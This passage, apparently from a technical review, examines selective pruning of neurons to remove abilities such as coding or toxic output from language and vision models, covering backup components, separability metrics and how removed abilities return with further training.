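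The late rise in accuracy could also come from how accuracy is measured. Pochinkov and Schoots's list of the most common Python tokens includes spaces, line breaks, brackets and the equals sign. A badly damaged model that predicted the same ten common tokens at every position would be right fairly often on a top-ten measure, even if it couldn't write any code. The researchers also use a stricter measure that ignores the 50 most common tokens. If the late rise disappeared under that measure, common tokens would be the likely cause.

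The freezing test that Gong and colleagues used on attention heads could separate the first two explanations. An experimenter would take the model just before the rise in accuracy, store the activations of the neurons that the next pruning step will keep, then prune and hold those neurons at their stored values. If accuracy on code still rose, the deleted neurons had been directly lowering it. If it didn't, the remaining neurons had caused the original rise by responding to the deletion, and a second test would be needed to show whether they had started to promote the right tokens or had only stopped suppressing them.

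Iterative pruning doesn't reliably prevent these rises in performance. The first selective pruning experiments, in 2023, re-scored the neurons in every round, and performance still sometimes rose after a late round. The lack of re-scoring in one-shot pruning therefore can't fully explain the rise seen there.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most recent comparisons of one-shot and iterative pruning concern compression, which aims to remove parts of a model while keeping all its abilities. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison on vision models and a small language model in which one-shot pruning was preferable when little was removed and iterative pruning did better when a lot was removed. The pattern resembles the one in OPT-1.3B, but the cause may differ. In compression work, "iterative" pruning usually includes training between rounds, as *One Shot vs.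 Iterative* (2025) defines it, so the model can relearn what it lost after each deletion.

*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) separates the two effects. Its method rescores the remaining neurons after each small removal, does not update their weights during pruning, and trains the model only once, at the end. One reason the paper gives is that redundancy should be judged relative to the current network.

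Hinostroza and colleagues came closest to tracing later rounds, and they also pruned without training between rounds. They measured the relevance of each block in Mistral-7B as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that is lost when the block is removed. If the model scores 60% where guessing gives 20%, and removing a block lowers the score to 40%, the block's relevance is 0.5. A block has negative relevance if removing it improves the score. They removed the least relevant block, measured the rest again, and repeated this until they had removed 8 of the 32 blocks.

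On the mathematics set, the ranking of blocks by importance changed sharply from round to round. Blocks before and after a deleted block gained importance, while others lost it. One-shot pruning removed blocks 16, 19, 21, 23, 26, 27, 28 and 29, which left an accuracy of 0.22. Iterative pruning also removed eight blocks, but a different set, and left an accuracy of 0.44. On a set of programming instructions, the ranking stayed fairly stable during the early rounds.

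This is good evidence that measuring again can matter a great deal when the score is causal. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers report accuracy on the same dataset they used to choose blocks. Iterative pruning fits its choices to that dataset eight times, compared with once for one-shot pruning. When they used the activity score based on the direction of the residual stream, the two procedures gave nearly identical results on the mathematics set. Under that score, deleting a block raised relevance in later blocks and changed nothing else. The small difference between the two procedures in OPT-1.3B may therefore reflect how activity scores behave more than how common backups are.

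Hinostroza and colleagues were trying to preserve an ability, so they deleted the least relevant block in each round. Pruning to remove an ability starts with the most relevant parts instead, which should make backup components take over sooner, but no one has published a comparable round-by-round record of which neurons selective pruning removes.

Later methods for removing abilities have adopted the neuron scores of Pochinkov and Schoots more often than their repeated rounds of pruning. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes MANU, a method for models that process both images and text. MANU ranks neurons by combining four activity measures similar to those of Pochinkov and Schoots, then sets the weights of the top share to zero. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) treats selective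 pruning as a predecessor but leaves the neurons in place. When a neuron behaves very differently on the two datasets, the method shifts the neuron's input towards values typical of the retain set while the model runs.

Studies of attention heads also still commonly rank the heads only once, on the intact model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ablates increasingly large sets of heads, from one head to all of them, taking each set from the top of the same fixed list. If a backup head becomes important partway through the ablations, its position on such a list does not change.

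The amount of a capability that survives a single removal varies widely. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that disabling five attention heads out of more than a thousand can make a model's mathematics performance collapse. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's improvement in predicting a random sequence the second time it appeared.

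The paper's other measurements suggest caution in attributing the remainder to backups. Each set of induction heads belongs to a larger group of heads, and the researchers also ablated the rest of the group and the whole group. In the four models where ablating the five induction heads alone had an effect, the losses from ablating the two parts separately added up to well over the loss from ablating the whole group. Backups produce the opposite pattern, in which the joint loss exceeds the sum. The two parts look more like steps in one process, where removing either already does much of the damage.

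### Jumps in the cut-off score

Under one-shot pruning, the cut-off, which is the lowest score among the neurons removed at each step, can only fall, because neurons are removed in order of score. Under iterative pruning it can also rise. In the 2023 experiments, it usually fell from round to round but sometimes jumped suddenly, which means that many neurons had become much more specific to code than they were a round earlier. Those runs scored neurons by how often they were active, not how strongly.

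Under the backup interpretation, neurons that had been quiet on code became active on it. Another explanation suggested at the time is that pruning had deleted neurons that suppressed ideas related to code, which let other neurons respond to those ideas again. A jump would then result from the loss of suppression and wouldn't require backup neurons.

The score can also jump because its denominator shrinks. A neuron that averages 0.4 on code and 0.2 on general text scores 2. If damage to the model reduces the neuron's average on general text to 0.02, its score rises to 20, even though its activity on code is unchanged. Recording both averages in each round would show which one had changed and would require no extra computation.

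### Gains in performance late in pruning

A rise in accuracy after a late round of iterative pruning has the same possible explanations as a rise under one-shot pruning. Experiments that removed whole blocks show that a deletion can improve a task by removing interference, without any backup taking over. In the intact Mistral-7B, removing block 23 raised accuracy on the mathematics set by about 25% and lowered it on the programming instructions by about 6%. Several other blocks that had appeared harmful to mathematics became neutral or useful once block 23 was gone. Block 31 became less important, perhaps because it had been correcting the effects of block 23.

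A gain seen in one pruning run of one model could also be an accident of that model. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (2026) removed components with large gradients, which one would expect to matter, from models trained from different random starting points. The removal was harmless in most models and catastrophic in others, and sometimes it improved accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. Repeating a pruning run with new samples of text would rule out sampling noise, but only pruning models from other training runs could show whether the gain is typical.

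### Toxicity that rebounds

Pochinkov and Schoots also used their method to make models produce fewer toxic comments. They sorted comments from a public dataset into a toxic forget set and a civil retain set, then pruned neurons in the attention layers of OPT-1.3B. An automatic classifier rated 1,000 texts that the model generated from a provocative opening. After they removed 0.5% of these neurons, the share of toxic texts fell from 1.5% to 0.1% and the average toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.01. After much more pruning, the share stayed low but the average score rose again.

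The pattern fits garbled output better than a restored ability to write toxic comments. If a backup had restored that ability, some clearly toxic texts should have returned as well. A classifier may give meaningless text a low but not negligible score, and if every text scored 0.05, the average would be higher than the intact model's even though no text came near the toxic range. Pochinkov and Schoots gave the same explanation for LLaMA 2 7B, where heavy pruning produced garbled text, a higher average score and no texts above the threshold. Reading a sample of the OPT texts would probably show which explanation is right.

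### The collapse of LLaMA 2 7B

The first pruning step on LLaMA 2 7B removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. This eliminated the clearly toxic texts and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second step of the same size, the MMLU score could fall to zero. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, went from about 8 to more than 100,000.

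Redundancy could explain this sequence. The first step may have removed a component that the whole model depends on, with a backup compensating until the second step removed the backup too. The damage would then appear all at once, as in the three-component model when A and B are both gone. But the backup would have to support language in general, because a model that had lost only its ability to write toxic comments would still predict ordinary text.

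Pochinkov and Schoots suspect instead that the second step deleted a few critical neurons with very large activations. Such a neuron can account for most of the residual stream's size, so removing it would cause normalisation to rescale everything else drastically. The collapse did not occur when they pruned only attention neurons, which suggests that the critical neurons are in the feed-forward layers. The selective pruning score does little to prevent such deletions, because it is a ratio that doesn't measure how much removing a neuron would damage the model. A neuron that averages 300 on toxic comments and 100 on civil ones scores 3, higher than the score of 2 for a neuron that averages 0.2 and 0.1.

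Deleting only the second step's neurons from the intact model would distinguish the two explanations. If the model collapsed, those neurons would have been critical from the start. If it kept working, the original collapse required both deletions, and redundancy between the two groups would be the more likely cause.

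## Measuring how far two tasks can be separated

Each round of selective pruning produces two accuracies, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. Plotting one against the other gives a pruning trajectory, which shows how much accuracy on the retain set drops with each further drop on the forget set.

### Reading the curve

Performance on the retain set goes on the horizontal axis and performance on the forget set goes on the vertical axis, each as a share of the intact model's performance. The intact model is at the top right, at (1, 1), and a model that has lost both abilities is at (0, 0). Each pruning round adds a point somewhere between them.

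If the points fall on the diagonal, both abilities decline at the same rate and the pruning has not separated them. If the curve bows below the diagonal, the forget task declines faster. In the ideal case, the method destroys the forget task completely before it harms the other task, so the curve drops straight down the right-hand edge to (1, 0) and then runs left along the bottom.

Random pruning is the baseline. Deleting neurons regardless of what they do should hurt both tasks about equally and give a line near the diagonal, but one task may be more fragile. If code survived random damage better than prose because so much of it is brackets and indentation, random pruning would give a line above the diagonal when code was the task to be removed. A selective method that only reached the diagonal would then still beat random pruning. The baseline therefore has to be measured on the same model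 and texts as the selective method. Pochinkov and Schoots tried both code and general text as the forget set, and random pruning's best score differed between the two. With general text as the forget set, some ways of pruning attention layers did worse than random pruning.

### The separability area

The 2023 experiments reduced each trajectory to one number, the area under it. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so doubling it gives a scale on which the diagonal scores 1:

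$$A = 2\int_0^1 f(r)\,dr, \qquad \text{separability} = 100\cdot|1 - A|$$

Here $r$ is the retained performance and $f(r)$ is the performance left on the forget set at that point. Perfect removal of the forget task gives $A = 0$ and a separability of 100%.

An example trajectory passes through the points (1, 1), (0.95, 0.6), (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.05) and (0, 0), where the first coordinate is retained performance. Joining the points with straight lines divides the area into four strips.

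| Retained performance | Average height of the strip | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.0400 |
| 0.95 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0600 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0375 |
| 0.5 to 0 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |

The strips add up to 0.15, so the scaled area is 0.30 and the separability is 70%. On this curve, removing 40% of the forget task also removes 5% of the other task, and removing 80% removes 20%. A separability of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of the forget task can be removed without affecting the other task.

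Because the formula takes an absolute value, areas of 0.30 and 1.70 both give 70%, so an experimenter can keep the axes fixed and prune in either direction. But a method meant to remove code could also score 70% if it removed general text instead, so the area is worth reporting next to the percentage.

In 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots instead used the largest gap between the two losses at any point in the pruning as the score. In the example, the losses are 40% and 5%, then 80% and 20%, then 95% and 50%. The gaps are 35, 60 and 45 points, so the score is 60.

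If the trajectory has a single corner and is otherwise straight, the separability percentage equals the largest gap. A smoothly bowed curve with a largest gap of $g$ (as a fraction) has a separability between $g$ and $1-(1-g)^2$, which for a gap of 0.6 means between 60% and 84%. The largest gap describes one pruned model that somebody could keep, whereas the area depends on the whole trajectory. In the example, 22.5 of the 70 points come from the part of the curve where the model has already lost more than half of the ability it was supposed to retain, and few people would want any of the models there.

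### Results for code, Python and images

The 2023 experiments covered Meta's OPT and Galactica models, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The figures are approximate.

| Pair of tasks | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | 45–65% | 65–75% |
| Python and code in many languages | under 10% at 125 million parameters | 25–35% at 6.7 billion parameters |

In the smallest models, selective pruning of Python looked almost the same as random pruning. Larger models did better on both pairs of tasks, and size mattered far more for the harder pair. The largest model here is small by current standards, though, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

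The 2024 results give individual points on the curve. When pruning had reduced OPT-6.7B's code accuracy by about 35%, its accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When code accuracy had fallen by about 80%, general accuracy had fallen by 20%. Code accuracy therefore fell about seven times as much as general accuracy up to the first point, but only about three times as much between the first and the second. If the rest of the curve lies between a straight line to zero and an immediate drop, these two points imply a separability of roughly 63% to 79%, which is consistent with the range from the year before.

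The two tasks look more separable in the same model when measured by perplexity. When pruning had multiplied the model's perplexity on code by 64, its perplexity on general text had only doubled. Perplexity grows exponentially with the average prediction error, so the error on code had risen six times as much as the error on general text.

Some image tasks come much closer to the rectangle. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned an image classifier to forget one of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset. Accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4%. Accuracy on mushrooms fell from 94.7% to 3.0%, while accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.3 points. In a separate test on ImageNet, recognising birds also separated well from recognising everything else. But a rocket is a much narrower target than programming, and a classifier can lose one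 label without losing anything it uses to recognise the other 99. A language model that can no longer match brackets or keep track of a name will do worse on many kinds of text.

### Neurons, heads and the parts that specialise

Most of these figures come from pruning feed-forward neurons. The individual numbers that an attention head computes before it writes to the residual stream can also be pruned one at a time. Pochinkov and Schoots call these attention neurons. The table gives the largest gap, in points, between losses on code and losses on general text.

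| Model | Gap when pruning feed-forward neurons | Gap when pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

In OPT, pruning feed-forward neurons was twice as selective as pruning attention neurons. In Pythia it made no difference.

Whole heads did worse than either. In a second comparison, on the top-ten measure without the 50 most common tokens, the gaps for whole heads were 15.1 in OPT, 15.1 in Galactica and 18.9 in Pythia. The gaps for feed-forward neurons were 65.6, 65.6 and 38.7, respectively. The OPT and Galactica values match to one decimal place for both heads and neurons, which is odd enough that those runs may be worth repeating.

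*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* gives evidence that attention heads can be specialised by task. In tests on six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, removing five heads could target mathematics, and writing code, swearing and rhyming could be targeted in the same way. These results are hard to reconcile with the view, suggested by the 2023 experiments, that feed-forward layers are specialised by task while attention heads serve tasks in general.

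Two differences in method probably explain much of the contrast. The 2024 experiments scored a head by the average activity of its neurons, which is a poor guide to causal effect. They also measured next-token accuracy, while a mathematics test counts only finished answers. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves about 90% of the problems. If pruning lowers its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves only about 35%. A nine-point loss on each step becomes a 55-point loss on the test, so the same damage would look far more selective there.

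### Why models with dropout separated better

Pochinkov and Schoots found that code and general text were easier to separate in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, which were all trained with dropout, than in Pythia, which was trained without it. They had expected dropout to make tasks harder to separate, because it encourages redundancy.

Redundancy within a task doesn't necessarily make it harder to separate from other tasks, because separation depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose a model relies on one group of neurons for code and has a backup group used only for code. Pruning has to remove both groups, which takes longer, but removing the backup doesn't hurt performance on general text. The backup makes the tasks harder to separate only if general text also relies on it.

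Dropout may well reduce that sharing. Networks seem to use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, so that any one neuron takes part in several unrelated features. This depends on groups of neurons cancelling out each other's unwanted effects, and dropout repeatedly breaks up those groups at random. Pochinkov and Schoots cite separate experiments from 2023 in which dropout suppressed superposition, and they suggest that dropout makes individual neurons more specific to a task. The comparison between layers gives this some support, because the feed-forward layers of OPT and Galactica had dropout and separated best.

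The evidence is still limited, since only one model family lacked dropout and the families differ in other ways. OPT's activation function turns negative values into exact zeros, while the other families use a smoother one. Galactica has no bias terms, and RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Galactica and Pythia share an activation function, but only in Galactica did feed-forward neurons separate clearly better than attention neurons, so the activation function can't be the whole explanation. The training data also differed, and no comparison isolates dropout, as in the work on self-repair. Pochinkov and Schoots propose adding dropout to attention neurons during training, which would test their explanation more directly than comparing more families.

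### Side effects in Mistral 7B

A trajectory compares two tasks, and the retain set averages over everything else. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) measured the effects of pruning on each kind of text separately. They pruned feed-forward neurons in Mistral 7B until accuracy on one of 19 kinds of text had fallen by about a fifth, then tested the model on each of the others and on a set of subject exams.

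Pruning to reduce accuracy on code left accuracy on most other kinds of text at 93% to 99% of its original level. The exception among the general collections was Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, which fell to 86%. Pruning for Stack Exchange was much less selective. When Pochinkov and colleagues reduced accuracy on Stack Exchange to 77%, accuracy on code fell to 76%.

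Pruning for philosophy papers showed an even larger asymmetry. It brought the papers down to 78% but the proceedings of the European Parliament down to 44%, whereas pruning for the proceedings left the papers at 98%. The proceedings are in many languages, so the pruning may have removed neurons that handle languages other than English, though this is only a guess. Separability depends on which of the two tasks is the forget set, so it is not a distance between them.

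Exam scores mostly changed as expected. Pruning for medical articles until next-token accuracy was at 79% lowered the score on a professional medicine exam to 65% of its original value. Pruning for code raised the abstract algebra score to 118% of its original value, but this gain is probably noise. The percentages for that exam all fit a starting score of 28 correct answers, which would make the gain only five questions.

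In an image transformer, the same method was selective when it cut accuracy on a group of classes by half, but much less selective when it cut accuracy by 80%. Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the attention layers, which they did not prune, still carried enough information to recognise the target classes. If so, the method was running out of relevant neurons and had begun to delete others, and pruning the attention layers as well might have kept it selective for longer.

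They also checked how many of the selected neurons two tasks had in common, and repeated the check on copies of the models with random, untrained weights. The untrained copies showed a broadly similar pattern of overlaps, although training changed the size of the overlaps. An untrained network has no abilities to separate, but its neurons still respond alike to similar inputs. Overlap between sets of active neurons therefore partly measures how similar the texts are, regardless of how the model handles them.

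Low overlap does not guarantee that two tasks can be separated. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that any two sets of individual weights chosen for different capabilities shared less than 3.3% of the weights in either set. Pruning for one capability still impaired others, possibly because the weights that mattered most for explaining a topic also contributed to refusing requests about it. In one Llama model, pruning could not remove the ability to detect harmful content without severely damaging the model as a whole.

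### Skills that do not line up with neurons

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied how far two tasks can be separated in networks small enough to control completely. Each input was a string of bits, six of which were control bits. The other bits were divided into groups of three. The control bits selected some of these groups, and the network had to decide whether the selected groups contained an odd number of ones. One family of tasks used groups 0, 1 and 2, separately and together, and another used groups 3, 4 and 5. The two families shared no bits, so the tasks did not require any neuron to serve both.

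Some neurons served both families of tasks. Michaud and colleagues pruned the neurons that mattered least for one family's combined task, removing as many as they could while a short period of further training still restored that task to 98% accuracy. In many networks, the same amount of training also restored some accuracy on the other family. It was too short to learn either combined task from scratch, so part of the unwanted skill must have survived the pruning.

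Networks with the same architecture, tasks and pruning method gave different results depending on their random initial weights. In some networks, the two families were too entangled for pruning to remove one cleanly. A separability figure from a single trained model may therefore be partly luck, and the figures for OPT, Galactica and Pythia all come from single models.

Michaud and colleagues undid the entanglement by training the networks further on one family, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together. They could then prune more heavily, and could not recover any trace of the other family at any level of pruning. Because this training creates separation by changing the weights, it does not show how separate the two families were before.

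Michaud and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that mattered for Python. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affected the model's loss on Python files, deleted the least important ones, and compared the result with deleting neurons at random. Deleting neurons by estimated importance gave a better model at first, but after a moderate amount of further training on Python, the two pruned models were practically equal, with losses of about 1.300 and 1.301 in one comparison. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama-3.2-1B does not contain distinct sets of Python and non-Python neurons, or at least none that their estimates can identify.

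This conflicts less than it may seem with the separability of 25% to 35% for Python. Michaud and colleagues looked for neurons they could remove while keeping the model's ability to predict Python. They did not compare a neuron's importance for Python with its importance for anything else, and they did not test the pruned language models on other text, so they had no second task to plot Python against. Retraining can also hide a real difference in where the skill was. The toy networks are better evidence that skills can spread over shared neurons.

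### Pruning on one image task and keeping nine

*A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer* (Iurada, Occhiena and Tommasi, 2025) reports a case where the curve stays near the diagonal even though the pruning uses data from only one task. The researchers divided 100 ImageNet classes into ten tasks, such as food, birds and vehicles. For each task in turn, they removed between 36% and 83% of the individual weights in several pretrained vision models, using only that task's images to judge which weights were unimportant. They then tested the pruned models on the other nine tasks.

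With the better scores, accuracy on the nine unseen tasks fell in parallel with accuracy on the task that had guided the pruning. Most of the weights that the model didn't need for food were also unnecessary for birds. The best score depended on the architecture. Weight size was a good guide in ResNet-50, an older design without attention, while the vision transformers needed scores that also accounted for how sharply the loss changes around each weight.

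The result for weight size is not surprising. A weight has the same size whatever images the model is shown, so this score can't favour one task over another. The scores that did use the images are more informative, but they only identified weights that the chosen task could do without. Unlike the ratio in selective pruning, the procedure of Iurada and colleagues did not reward harm to the other nine tasks. A model may have many weights that no task needs and a smaller number that only the bird task needs. Removing the first kind gives a diagonal, even if removing the second kind would give a bowed curve in the same model.

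### What moves the number

How far two tasks can be separated depends on the unit of ablation, as the comparison between neurons and whole heads has shown, and that unit need not be a component. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) ablates capabilities through low-rank edits, which change a weight matrix along a few directions that can cut across many neurons. If a skill is spread over neurons as Michaud and colleagues describe, low-rank edits might separate tasks that deleting neurons cannot.

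The datasets limit the highest possible score, because the 2023 experiments did not filter out the code that makes up a tenth of The Pile. A perfect method, which removes all coding ability and nothing else, would still lower accuracy on the unfiltered Pile by about a tenth, since the model would fail on that code. The trajectory would run from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0), giving a scaled area of 0.1 and a score of 90%. The 2024 experiments filtered out some of the code, which raises the maximum score but makes the two years' figures harder to compare.

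The measured gap also depends on whether accuracy losses are raw or relative to the starting accuracy. OPT-1.3B starts at 70.5% accuracy on code and 51.3% on general text. If pruning destroys both abilities completely, the relative losses are equal and the gap is zero, but the gap in raw percentage points is 19, even though the pruning has separated nothing. Ignoring the most common tokens also changes the result, and in the two 2024 comparisons, feed-forward neurons in Galactica had an advantage over attention neurons of 11 points on one metric and 31 on the other.

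Accuracy on the forget task alone can't show that two tasks are separable. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that, in language models specialised for one task, deleting the neurons most selective for that task brought the models close to failure at about 5% and to complete collapse near 10%. Deleting neurons associated with other material caused a gradual decline even at 35%. The selective neurons clearly mattered, but the collapsed models also produced incoherent and meaningless text, so the deletion had probably damaged language in general along with the task.

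All of these choices affect the result, and a different scoring rule might find a more selective set of neurons in the same model. A measured trajectory is therefore a lower bound on how far the two tasks can be separated. If a method removes 80% of code accuracy while removing 20% of accuracy on general text, at least that much separation is possible with that unit and that metric. A curve near the diagonal shows only that the method failed to find anything better among the few sets it tried. In a model with 200,000 feed-forward neurons, selective pruning in 50 rounds tries 50 of the $2^{200{,}000}$ possible sets.

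## What returns when a pruned model is trained further

A pruning trajectory records accuracy immediately after each deletion. It doesn't show how easily the lost ability would return if someone trained the pruned model further, which anyone with its weights can do. Training also changes the weights, which self-repair does not, so a neuron that never responded to code can learn to respond to it and take over.

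The deleted neurons themselves usually can't return once their weights and biases are zero, as in selective pruning. Write $a$ for the neuron's activation, $z$ for the layer's input and $e$ for the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The gradients for the neuron's weights are then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out}}} = a\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{in}}} = (w_{\text{out}} \cdot e)\,\sigma'(0)\,z$$

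The gradient on $w_{\text{out}}$ is zero because the usual activation functions output zero when their input is zero, and the gradient on the neuron's input weights is zero because $w_{\text{out}}$ is zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves the neuron dead, and the remaining components have to do any relearning.

### Relearning location names

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tracked where a pruned concept reappeared. They used DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2, probably the smallest version, since their results list 12 layers. They first trained each model for three epochs (passes through the data) to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text.

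To find the neurons for location names, the researchers compared each neuron's average activation on location words with its average on other words, and ranked the neurons by the difference. They deleted the top-ranked half of the model's neurons, then retrained the model on the original task for up to eight epochs. The paper's numbering suggests that its "neurons" are entries in the vectors passed between layers, so deleting them isn't directly comparable with pruning feed-forward neurons.

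The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| | Intact | Pruned | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons removed | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons removed | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons removed | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

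Pruning cut DistilBERT's score on the task to near zero, so self-repair had compensated for very little of the loss. Two epochs of retraining restored nearly all of the lost performance. But the intact model had needed only three epochs to learn the task, and the retraining data again contained plenty of location names. The fast recovery could therefore be ordinary learning by a model that already knew English, without help from any remnant of the deleted skill.

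The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the location neurons, so the neurons ranked highest were not the ones this model relied on most. The retrained model also performed better than the original, which suggests the original had not finished learning.

Lo and colleagues found that the concept moved towards earlier layers. In the intact DistilBERT, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to locations, at 22%. After pruning and retraining, its share fell to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly over the layers.

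Some of this shift may come from the pruning itself, which removed the most responsive neurons, many of them in late layers. These figures compare the retrained model with the intact one instead of the freshly pruned one. The DistilGPT2 figures are also inconsistent. The last layer of the intact model has 26% of the responsive neurons in one table and 7% in another, so one table may have its columns in the wrong order.

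Lo and colleagues compared the words that most activated each neuron before pruning and after retraining. One DistilBERT neuron had responded to words including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, it still responded to "Egyptian", but also to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". They suggest that such neurons were "primed" to relearn locations because they already represented something similar.

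The evidence for priming as a general rule is weak, and Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar top words whether or not they had come to respond to location names. When the researchers pruned person names from DistilBERT, the two layers that responded most strongly to person names after retraining had the lowest average similarity to their earlier versions, at 0.11 and 0.04 on a scale where 1 is identical. Even a primed neuron need not be a backup component, because its contribution may have grown only because training changed its weights.

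### Recovery in mathematics and code models

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* tested recovery in newer and larger models, the versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers ran prompts from each model's own task and from two unrelated ones, reading comprehension and everyday dialogue. They then scored every feed-forward neuron by

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

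where each $\mu$ is the neuron's mean absolute activation on one kind of prompt, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all prompts and $\epsilon$ is again a small constant. Every layer lost the same share of its neurons.

When the models collapsed after losing the top-scoring 10% or so, their output on reading comprehension and dialogue stayed fairly close to the intact models' output. The collapse therefore looks more specific to the task than the incoherent answers alone suggest, although the researchers measured similarity of meaning, not correctness.

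Performance declined more slowly after the lowest-scoring neurons were deleted. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems or short programming tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Intact | 30% removed | 35% removed | 35% removed, then trained | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5 | 68.7 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 44% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0 | 47.4 | 22.4 | 51.3 | 47% |
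| Code, 7B | 85.4 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 68.3 | 59% |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 43% |

At 35%, the larger models kept more than half of their original accuracy, but the smaller mathematics model kept about a quarter and the smaller code model about a tenth.

The researchers did the further training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained each model for two epochs on about 7,000 examples of its task. Some of the recovery may come from the model regaining the ability to finish an answer. After 35% pruning, the smaller code model repeated itself endlessly or failed to stop on 92% of prompts, and further training cut this to 1.5%. This matters less for the larger mathematics model, because it usually gave a correct answer before it began to repeat itself, and the researchers counted those answers as correct.

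The paper reports further training only for models that had lost their least task-specific neurons. These results show that a damaged specialist model can be partly repaired while most of its specialised neurons remain. The paper does not report further training for the models that collapsed after losing their most task-specific neurons, which is the case that matters most for removing an ability. Finding out whether the other 90% of their neurons could learn mathematics again, and how quickly, would take one more training run per model.

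### Retraining cost as a measure of removal

The amount of training needed to restore an ability is a second measure of removal, alongside the trajectory. Pochinkov and Schoots mention one version, the anamnesis index, which Chundawat and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is a ratio:

$$\text{anamnesis index} = \frac{t(\text{model after removal})}{t(\text{model never trained on the forget set})}$$

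Here $t$ is the number of training steps a model needs to come close to the original model's performance on the forget set. The index is $t$ for the pruned model divided by $t$ for a model that never saw the data. For example, if the pruned model needs 100 steps and the other model needs 1,000, the index is 0.1. A value near 1 means that relearning takes about as long as learning for the first time, while a value well below 1 means that the removal left something useful behind.

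Pochinkov and Schoots expected methods like theirs to eradicate a behaviour rather than cover it up, but they did not calculate the index because retraining language models is expensive, so their expectation is untested. A backup that survived pruning should lower the index, even if accuracy on the forget set had fallen to zero. Surviving fragments of the primary components would lower it too, so a low value wouldn't show that a backup had survived. The index can't be calculated from Lo and colleagues' results either, because they had no pruned model that had never learned the task.

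Deeb and Roger designed a test that doesn't need a second model. They give an attacker some of the facts that a method was supposed to remove, and check whether training on those facts brings back other removed facts that nobody could guess from them. If the other facts return, they must still have been in the weights, because the training text didn't contain them. The test suits isolated facts better than skills such as coding, because training on some programs also teaches a model to write others.

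*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can restore content that a model had supposedly forgotten. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compares the weight changes during erasure and recovery in networks that encode logical clauses. Recovery mostly reversed the erasure, restoring the old mechanism rather than building a new one.

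The erasure may also have hidden the knowledge without removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn, during unlearning, to keep the model from expressing knowledge it still holds elsewhere. Further training could then restore the knowledge by weakening those neurons. A deleted neuron cannot return, but related knowledge may survive in other neurons.

A need for extensive retraining is also ambiguous. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on web text after filtering out the most medical fifth of it. In one version, they also added a step after every 50 training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. A model of about a billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to match a model trained on the unfiltered text, about 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone.

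Filtering leaves some medical knowledge in the training data, so the extra steps may have removed more of it. But they may also have made the model harder to teach, in which case the ratio measures resistance to learning as well as missing knowledge. The advantage was smaller on medical questions, where models trained with finer filtering had caught up by the end of retraining. 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in its original training.

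### Training a model with a removable part

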